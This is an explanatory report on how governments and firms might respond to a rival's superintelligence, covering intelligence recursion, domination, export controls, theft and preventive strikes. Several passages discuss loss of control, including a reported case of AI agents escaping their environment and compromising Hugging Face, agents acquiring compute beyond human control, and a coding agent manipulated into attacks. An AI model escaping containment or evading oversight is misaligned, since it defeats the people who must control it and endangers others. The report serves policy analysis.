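# Countermeasures against a threatening superintelligence: how states and firms might respond

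## What superintelligence is and whom it could threaten

Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026 nobody has built one, but some of the world's richest companies are trying to. A state or firm that expects somebody else to build one first may conclude that its security, independence or business is in danger. A countermeasure is anything it then does to stop, delay, match or survive that superintelligence. Countermeasures include copying the technology, sabotaging it, bombing the buildings that house it and agreeing with rivals that nobody will build it.

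Suppose a government's intelligence service reports that a company in a rival country has turned its research over to its own AI. The AI systems propose experiments, run them and train their successors, and every month the company has a noticeably better model. The company is the leader, meaning the actor closest to superintelligence, and the government is a laggard, meaning an actor behind the leader. The government does not know whether the improvement will continue for two more months or twenty, whether the company's engineers still understand what they are making, or what the rival country's politicians would do with the result. It may not even get a report this clear. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the arrival of human-level AI might be "neither discrete nor observable".

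### From human-level AI to a decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. CNAS requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require work at least as good as that of the most competent humans. These differences probably explain some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. A few researchers hold that it is already here, whereas 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, though Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have fallen fast since then. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice.

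In the usual account, AI gets from human level to superintelligence by automating AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the term intelligence recursion for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They mean many systems working on the next generation, rather than one program editing its own code. In their example, a single AI does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and its owner makes 10,000 copies of it. On paper, the copies supply the labour of a million researchers (10,000 × 100) who never sleep.

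In their cautious case, Hendrycks and colleagues assume a tenfold speed-up overall rather than a millionfold one, which is enough to fit a decade of AI development into a year. Most of the uncertainty is about how far the speed-up would fall short of a million. A researcher who thinks 100 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, and all 10,000 copies share one stock of chips. How much these limits would slow progress is an open question, and the factor of ten is only an illustrative assumption. If it is roughly right, each month of the rival company's recursion would bring ten months of progress at the old pace, and a government that took half a year to agree on a response would be five years of progress behind.

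Recursive self-improvement can level off if improvements get harder with each generation. If it continues quickly without leveling off, the result is what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. This process can begin before AGI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, treats AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work as separate milestones, and his group forecasts that the automation of research will come first. A laggard that relies on AGI as its warning sign could therefore miss the start of recursive self-improvement.

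No company has fully automated AI development, but automation is well under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how one leading lab moved from chatbots that supplied short code snippets to agents that write entire files. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported company figures showing that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code going into production. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and The Decoder calls the real gain in productivity unclear. Lifland quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human intervention but may be able to "in the near future".

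A recursion matters to outsiders because it could end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or group of rivals can stop its holder from getting its way. Analysts disagree about whether any lead could grow that large. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat those deterrents too, perhaps by locating every missile submarine or building an impenetrable missile defence. Only a strategic monopoly would give a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state, which could otherwise still threaten retaliation. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that has them could be helpless much earlier.

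### What a state or a firm has to lose

A state's long-term interests are its survival, its sovereignty (the ability to make its own decisions) and its relative power. Hendrycks and colleagues argue, as many scholars of international relations do, that states have no central authority to protect them, so they try to keep up with their rivals out of necessity rather than a wish to dominate. On this view, a state could become richer and healthier thanks to a neighbour's superintelligence and still consider itself worse off, because the neighbour has gained far more and could later withdraw the benefits, even if it has promised to be generous.

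A firm's corresponding interests are its independence, its market and its mission. It can lose them to something far short of superintelligence. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that the Chinese company DeepSeek, then almost unknown, wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks in early 2025. Governments as well as competitors can threaten a firm's independence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" that would channel AI chips into a single government-led compound. It would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, so companies that had planned to use those chips would have little say.

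Mission matters because some AI companies were founded on a view of how the technology should arrive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. Readers may discount this account because Amodei is the company's chief executive. Still, a firm with such a mission could see a careless rival's superintelligence as a threat even while its own sales were rising. Most firms have no comparable mission, and their owners can sell the business. Citizens have no similar way out when their state loses its sovereignty, which is one reason to expect states to accept greater risks than firms in their own defence.

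### Domination, loss of control and displacement

**Domination** is harm from whoever controls the system. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the sole owner of a superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and add that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime impossible to dislodge. If other governments knew that resistance was hopeless, they would give way without being attacked. Fear of domination might lead a laggard to sabotage the leader, but it also keeps the leader from stopping. Amodei, for example, rejects a halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build superintelligence first.

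**Loss of control** is harm from a system that nobody commands. According to Rendall and colleagues, a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped human control could itself end up on top of that hierarchy. It could harm people without being hostile to them, for instance by consuming resources they need while pursuing other goals. This could happen if developers specified its objectives badly, or trained it to behave well for reasons that no longer held outside training. Hendrycks and colleagues add two routes that involve no runaway research. Somebody could release a dangerous system on purpose, or companies and armies could hand over one decision after another to AI until humans had no practical way to take them back.

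A small version of the problem has already occurred. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. The article also describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, on agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control. The escape is good evidence that current systems cross boundaries their developers set, but much weaker evidence that a future system could withstand a determined effort to shut it down. Hendrycks and colleagues regard loss of control as the default outcome of a full-speed recursion because they consider present safeguards unreliable and think nobody can safely rehearse the later stages.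 Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and cite a 2023 review that found extreme confidence hard to justify in either direction.

**Economic displacement** can happen without conquest or an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to turn capital into labour, so that whoever owns enough advanced chips can run the equivalent of a large skilled workforce, and countries with fewer chips fall behind. A firm could lose its customers to a competitor that had broken no law and meant no harm. But CNAS stresses that an owner of AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that it does more cheaply than the alternatives, and that in some cases the owner might not be able to turn technical ability into wealth or power at all.

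Which countermeasures make sense for a government or a company's board depends on which danger it has in mind, because a measure that helps against one can do nothing for another, or make it worse. A laggard that builds its own superintelligence gains some protection against domination but adds another system that could slip from control. Sharing safety techniques with the leader lowers the risk of an accident but also gives the leader a more obedient system, which it would need to dominate others. Even a perfectly safe superintelligence in peaceful hands could put most of its owner's competitors out of business.

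### Preventive and pre-emptive action

Attacks and sabotage can be classified by how close the attacker believes the danger is. Preventive action aims to stop a threat that the attacker expects but does not consider imminent. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. China had no bomb until 1964 and was not about to attack, but American officials worried about what a nuclear-armed China might do years later. They eventually left the programme alone.

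Pre-emptive action means striking first because an attack seems imminent. The standard example is Israel's destruction of most of the Egyptian air force on 5 June 1967. Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Israel's government said war was about to begin. Historians still argue over whether it was. Whether a strike counts as pre-emptive depends on what the attacker believes, and a government has a strong incentive to describe a preventive war as a pre-emptive one.

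By this standard, nearly every attack on an AI project would be preventive. Destroying a data centre to stop a superintelligence that might exist next year resembles the American plans for China much more than the Israeli strike, because an unfinished superintelligence is not an attack. Writers on AI sometimes use "preventive" and "preemptive" interchangeably. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that rests on the threat of preventive sabotage. Elsewhere they call a government AI compound "vulnerable to preemptive attack", although its research would still be under way. Fast recursive self-improvement would make the distinction harder to draw, since only weeks might separate a promising research programme from a system its owner could use against others.

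### The race in December 2026

Three American companies lead, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Gul counts dozens of competitive developers in China. The leading labs also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons between public models may understate the gap. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier measured an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In July 2026 the gap seemed to vanish when Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat leading American models in a front-end coding test, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But government testers placed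 it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, whereas Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months. These figures can both be right, because a few points at the top of a test may take months to gain.

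A lag of months matters more when the leader is moving faster. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind, less than earlier Chinese models had been, and added that "the months are denser now". With the tenfold speed-up from the illustration above, six months of recursion would produce five years of progress at the old pace. A laggard with equal chips and skill that began its own recursion six months after the leader would reach each stage six months late, and during those six months the leader would have a far larger lead in capability over its nearest rival than any AI developer has ever had.

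## Whether one actor's superintelligence endangers the rest

A developer with a six-month head start in a recursion would be far ahead of everyone else, but the lead alone harms nobody. Sabotage and air strikes make sense only if the lead would eventually become dangerous. The usual argument that it would has three premises:

1. An intelligence recursion turns a small lead into a large one.
2. The large lead becomes military or economic dominance.
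3. Whoever holds that dominance uses it against others.

The argument requires all three premises to be true. A government that gave each premise even odds, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the whole argument a one in eight chance of being right (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). These odds are only illustrative, but one in eight is still a large risk when a country's independence is at stake. A separate danger is that the leader loses control of its system and everybody suffers.

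### Whether a small lead grows

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that the first to build superintelligence could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues cite the book for this claim. Bostrom compares how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence with how far the runner-up is behind. If the transition takes days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. If it takes decades, several projects go through it together and none pulls far ahead. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible. The winner of a fast transition might use its decisive strategic advantage to set up a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top and no effective rival.

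Sceptics doubt that AI would improve quickly. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose critique Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest, argues that improvements get harder to find as research advances, and that one slow step can hold up all the others. But in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress in general would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Their answers are weak evidence because they are guesses about something nobody has seen.

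A lead could also be narrow. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers "spiky" AI that is extraordinary at a few things, such as hacking, and ordinary at the rest. It notes, however, that models have so far tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so the first developer to cross one threshold would probably be the first to cross many.

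### Why the gap matters more than the date

Suppose the leader reaches superintelligence L months before the laggard and needs D months to turn its system into something rivals cannot resist, such as a deployed weapon. The leader succeeds before the laggard has a superintelligence only if D is smaller than L. The laggard would also need time to build a defence, so the leader's window is somewhat longer than L. This comparison does not depend on the date of arrival, so a leader that arrives in 2030 with a two-year lead is more dangerous by this measure than one that arrives in 2028 with a two-month lead. An earlier arrival does, however, leave everyone less time to prepare.

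Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of seven months. That would be enough time to develop a cyberweapon that took three weeks, but not to build a missile shield that took five years.

An actor that is behind can catch up immediately by stealing the leader's newest model, but it will fall behind again unless it steals the next model too or improves its copy as fast as the leader improves the original. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first.

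A stolen model still needs chips. In the earlier illustration, the leader ran 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, and a thief with a tenth of the chips could run only 1,000. Nobody knows whether the thief's research would be ten times slower or only a little slower. Pruet and colleagues treat a closely related question as one of the main uncertainties in the field, namely whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster.

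Imitation can also be legal. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese survey of the state of AI, Zhou (周, 2026) notes that Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 all have public weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies and universities can download these models and run them on their own servers. A country with no leading lab is therefore never much further behind than the best free model, if it has the chips to run it. Zhou concludes that the gap between China and the United States keeps narrowing.

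During recursive self-improvement, though, the leader would have good reason to release nothing, so comparisons of public models would no longer reflect the gap between it and its rivals. China also has unreleased models. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

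### From a large lead to dominance

Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study, lists five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or loss of control
- political effects further downstream

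Some of these mechanisms could weaken the country that builds AGI. An accident would reduce its power, and the political effects could either strengthen or weaken it. Stokes recommends programmes to stop AGI from eroding social cohesion, at home as well as abroad. None of the mechanisms raises a country's power automatically, since, as Stokes stresses, the attempt to turn AGI into wealth or influence may fail.

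The economic route could, at best, produce very fast growth. Pruet and colleagues cite Epoch AI modelling in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years if AGI requires a training run no more than 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. A country that kept such growth to itself could outspend everyone else.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that one actor's superintelligence would endanger the rest. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, budgets and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Fearon adds that wealth no longer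 enables a state to conquer others. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A richer state could still dominate in other ways, such as dictating the terms of trade, which a nuclear arsenal does little to prevent.

#### Superweapons and nuclear deterrence

A strategic monopoly, meaning superiority that defeats even nuclear deterrents, would require new weapons. Besides submarine detection and missile defence, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI that pinpoints mobile missile launchers and a "fog of war machine" that uses elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions. They also describe subnuclear superweapons, such as new drones and electromagnetic pulse devices, and allow for weapons nobody has thought of yet, since a superintelligence would speed up all military research.

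Pruet and colleagues show how this might work at sea. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old pace. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed, but sensing would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected by the end of that submarine's life.

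Fearon doubts that any of this would end nuclear deterrence. The leader would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of an enemy's weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously, with thousands of machines and people performing as planned. If the plan had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that every step would work is about 37 percent. Backups would improve the odds, but the attacker could not rehearse the operation against the real enemy, and without that test data even a superintelligence would not know what the odds were.

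The defender would also respond, perhaps by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Fearon's colleague Andrew Lim suggests that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. To get past a missile shield, a state could use missiles that change course in flight, or weapons other than missiles, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon thinks Moscow developed Poseidon partly because it feared American missile defences.

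The strength of this argument depends partly on timing. Decoys and new submarine bases take time, and Fearon concedes that having time to adjust would help a defender. But the leader faces delays too. A transparent ocean requires sensors in the water and a missile shield requires interceptors, and both take time to build however quickly an AI designs them. Cyberweapons are much quicker to deploy, but defenders can limit their effect by keeping critical systems off the network. The weapons that would do most to defeat a nuclear deterrent therefore seem to be among the slowest to build, so a seven-month lead looks short.

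The answer also depends on how one reasons about a mind far better than ours. Fearon says that if one may assume any capability that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research immediately, so he prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They compare humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon is more convincing about the superweapons that people have named, but his argument is much weaker for those nobody has named, and for the many states that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally with them.

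#### Ordinary battlefields

For those states, the question is whether superintelligence would win conventional wars. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that its advantages would be real but limited. In war, both sides learn to be unpredictable. If a general tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes, a perfect intelligence that must commit its forces beforehand will still guess wrong half the time. Even brilliant plans are risky. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on Allied generals failing to realize in time that the main attack would come through the Ardennes. An AGI might have found the same plan, but the plan would still have depended on that mistake.

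Speed has limits too. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. Any system that gave one side a large advantage would become the other side's main target. An army that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing destroyed equipment, so its factories would limit what it could do. Weisiger also expects an early military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could find.

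Weisiger's case is most convincing when both armies are modern. Weisiger accepts that the gap between advanced and backward armies would widen, and Fearon allows that a state could gain a great deal in the short run if it could root out every enemy intrusion into its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications. Pruet and colleagues explain how even a modest edge in planning might matter. Some military moves look good for several steps and turn out badly only later, so a planner who looks ten steps ahead can avoid a trap at the tenth step that a planner who looks nine steps ahead would miss.

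### Whether the holder would use it

An actor capable of dominating others may not intend to do so. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom discusses this case and gives several reasons why human organisations hold back, including uncertainty, the sacrifices a takeover would require and internal disagreement. A superintelligence could weaken all of these restraints by making coercion easier and its results more predictable. The precedent is also imperfect because America's early arsenal was small and probably did not give it a decisive advantage.

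Even a well-intentioned leader might look threatening. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States race ahead and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is unlikely to reassure anyone who expects to fall behind.

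An actor that uses its advantage may still not get what it wants. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, and that a lack of military power was not the cause. People might resist an occupier even more stubbornly if they suspected that an AI had written every friendly message. But this is limited comfort to a threatened government, which could lose power long before the occupier failed. The government also could not rely on a promise of restraint, because nobody could enforce the promise later (the commitment problem).

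### When the leader loses control

A rival's superintelligence can also harm a state when the rival intends no harm. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's loss of control would endanger every other state. This could happen even if nobody had converted the technology into power, and a state two weeks behind the leader would be as exposed as one two years behind. A narrow gap may even add to the danger, since a leader with a close rival has more reason to skimp on safety.

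Nuclear deterrence is not much help against an escaped AI either. Governments fear retaliation because they have cities to lose, and an escaped AI might have nothing comparable. Fearon says he has no considered view on artificial agents that threaten security by themselves, so his case against panic doesn't cover this danger.

The risk also grows with the number of developers. If five developers each ran an independent 5 percent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). Real risks would be correlated because developers use similar methods, but the least cautious developer could still decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

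Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but an AI that seeks power may not be able to take it. Some philosophers think a superintelligence would adopt the values that impartial and ideally rational humans would hold. Rendall and colleagues reply that it might recognise those values without acting on them.

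Even a low probability would justify concern. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage risk rather than fall behind. A third country therefore has reason to worry about an ally's project as well as an enemy's.

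### Acting on a false belief

Governments act on their beliefs about a rival's AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of which is permanently behind and must either attack the leader's AI programme or wait. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, attacking leaves the trailing country worse off than waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring decisive advantage, attacking may seem less bad than waiting. Roughly, an attack becomes tempting when the probability of being dominated, multiplied by the harm of domination, exceeds the harm of attacking. A government that considered domination ten times worse than the war it would start might attack once it put the probability above 10 percent, even if the true probability were zero.

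Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that fear that a rival is close to a disarming first strike could provoke preventive action, even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Weisiger thinks military AI will be politically destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about how quickly it will matter. Fearon considers a premeditated nuclear strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

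Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster development would be safer. Kreps sees danger in the long period before AGI, when rivals can only guess at each other's progress, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners. A faster race would shorten the period of guessing only if it were also transparent, and competitors have strong reasons to keep secrets. Pruet and colleagues add that believing there is still time to respond can itself be stabilising, which favours a slower race.

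Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the belief in irreversible dominance took hold among American policymakers. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, who later co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared for competition with China. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage, and warns that a strategy built on an incomplete understanding could do more harm than the threat itself. Governments can also make the opposite mistake. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leaves them unprepared for a loss of control.

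### How Beijing sees AGI

China is the most important laggard, so much depends on whether its leaders share the American belief. Stokes examines Chinese policy through four lenses and concludes that it is a "messy" mixture of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology. American Affairs calls this perhaps the most influential Chinese view and compares it to seeing AI as something like electricity. Another school, which appears in recent national planning documents, expects robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, rather than ever larger language models, to bring progress towards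 AGI.

Xinhua's (新华社) *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary on Xi Jinping's July speech, calls AI a new engine of economic growth that must remain safe and controllable. It quotes Xi as saying that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo.

Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the country's internet regulator oversaw a 2024 safety framework that warned of future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt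 Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. However, the *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

For China, other worries may be more pressing. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (The News International, 2026) reports that Chen also sees AI as an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart.

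Chinese companies may be ahead of their government in thinking about AI that improves itself. The blogger jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that these companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

Public statements are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders say in private, and a government that was secretly racing would have reason to sound relaxed. Even so, Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. If Beijing does not expect the first superintelligence to decide the competition for good, it has less reason to attack an American project or rush its own. That could change if American officials keep saying that the winner takes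 all.

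## What a threatened state can do short of attack

A government that believes a rival's superintelligence would endanger it, correctly or not, has eight broad responses.

| Response | Aim | Speed | Cost | Deniability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Build an equal system | Months for a close rival, years for others | Very high | Low, since large data centres are visible | Partial: the project can stop, but the knowledge remains |
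| Copy | Get the leader's model without developing it | Immediate once the theft succeeds | Low, apart from the chips to run it | High | Low: the victim cannot be sure of getting every copy back |
| Deny inputs | Slow the rival by withholding chips and machines | Months to years | Lost sales, friction with allies | None, since the rules are public | High on paper, but the rival's new factories remain |
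| Harden | Survive whatever the rival builds | Years | Moderate to high | Rarely needed | High |
| Align with the leader | Share its protection and technology | Weeks to years | Loss of independence | Low | Falls as dependence grows |
| Bargain | Agree on limits | Months to years | Limits on one's own project | Low, except for secret talks | High until one side pulls ahead |
| Sabotage | Delay the rival covertly | Days to months | Moderate, plus the risk of retaliation | Medium to high | Medium: the rival can repair damage, but distrust lasts |
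| Strike | Destroy the project | Hours to days | Possibly a major war | Very low | None |

These judgements are rough. Speed means how long a response takes to change the balance between the two sides. Copying, denial, hardening and alignment don't require an attack, a race or a treaty, but they suit different states. China is a near-equal rival, some months behind, with strong AI companies, many chips and nuclear weapons. A middle power such as Australia or the Netherlands has money and skilled people but no developer of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day).

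### Copying the leader's model

A trained model is a file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would take up about 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard disk. Training such a model is expensive, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of frontier AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If costs tripled every year, a thief who could save $1 billion by stealing this year's model could save $9 billion by stealing one made two years later.

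Theft also suits a laggard that wants to avoid a crisis. It damages nothing, and the leader keeps its own copy and may not notice for months. The laggard learns how far the leader has got, which might calm a government that had overestimated the danger.

AI is making espionage cheaper. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and it attributed the group to the Chinese state. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, but only a few intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the agent's findings because it made some up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full AI attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65, though no public model completed the attack. Neither case involved the weights of a frontier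 model, which a leading lab can guard much more closely than an ordinary company guards its network.

A state's companies can also copy a model by distillation, training their own model on its outputs. That requires access to the model, and a leader would probably keep its best systems to itself during an intelligence recursion.

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them, along with chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and puts China's share at about an eighth. So even if China stole the leader's best model and pooled every chip it could reach, it might run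 far fewer AI researchers than the leader.

A stolen model would quickly become outdated during recursive self-improvement, and the thief would struggle to improve it, because the weights do not include the training data or the engineers' experience. For China, theft could close the gap for a few weeks and perhaps give it time for something else. A middle power would gain less, since it can already download the best open-weight models for free. It also gets most of its advanced chips from American companies and most of its protection from American forces, and it could lose both if Washington caught it stealing.

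### Denying the rival chips

Export controls try to leave a rival with good researchers but too few chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American controls are aimed at advanced AI rather than semiconductors. A chip shortage hurts a rival more as frontier models need more chips. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 AI chips, and experts quoted in the paper think a training run in 2030 could take millions.

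A government can withhold chips from a rival, which limits what the rival can train soon. It can also withhold the machines that make chips, which limits what the rival can manufacture for years. The machines are easier to withhold because so few countries make them. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States adds 41 percent of the value in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan add 24 percent each.

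Cutting off the supply of chips is an option mainly for whoever controls that supply. The United States can use it to stop China from catching up, but China cannot cut off OpenAI's chips. China's nearest equivalent is its control over rare earths, which many industries need, but restricting them is a much less direct way to slow an AI project.

#### The rules in late 2026

American controls on advanced chips began in October 2022 but have not tightened steadily since. In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China under earlier rules, and in July it reversed that decision. In December it announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. The licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires buyers to screen remote users and requires independent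 laboratories to check every shipment.

Few H200s reached China at first. A US official told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China then let in limited numbers for ByteDance and Tencent but required each company to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the third quarter. It had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

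Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also rent restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to close this route, effective 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the computing power of 760 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

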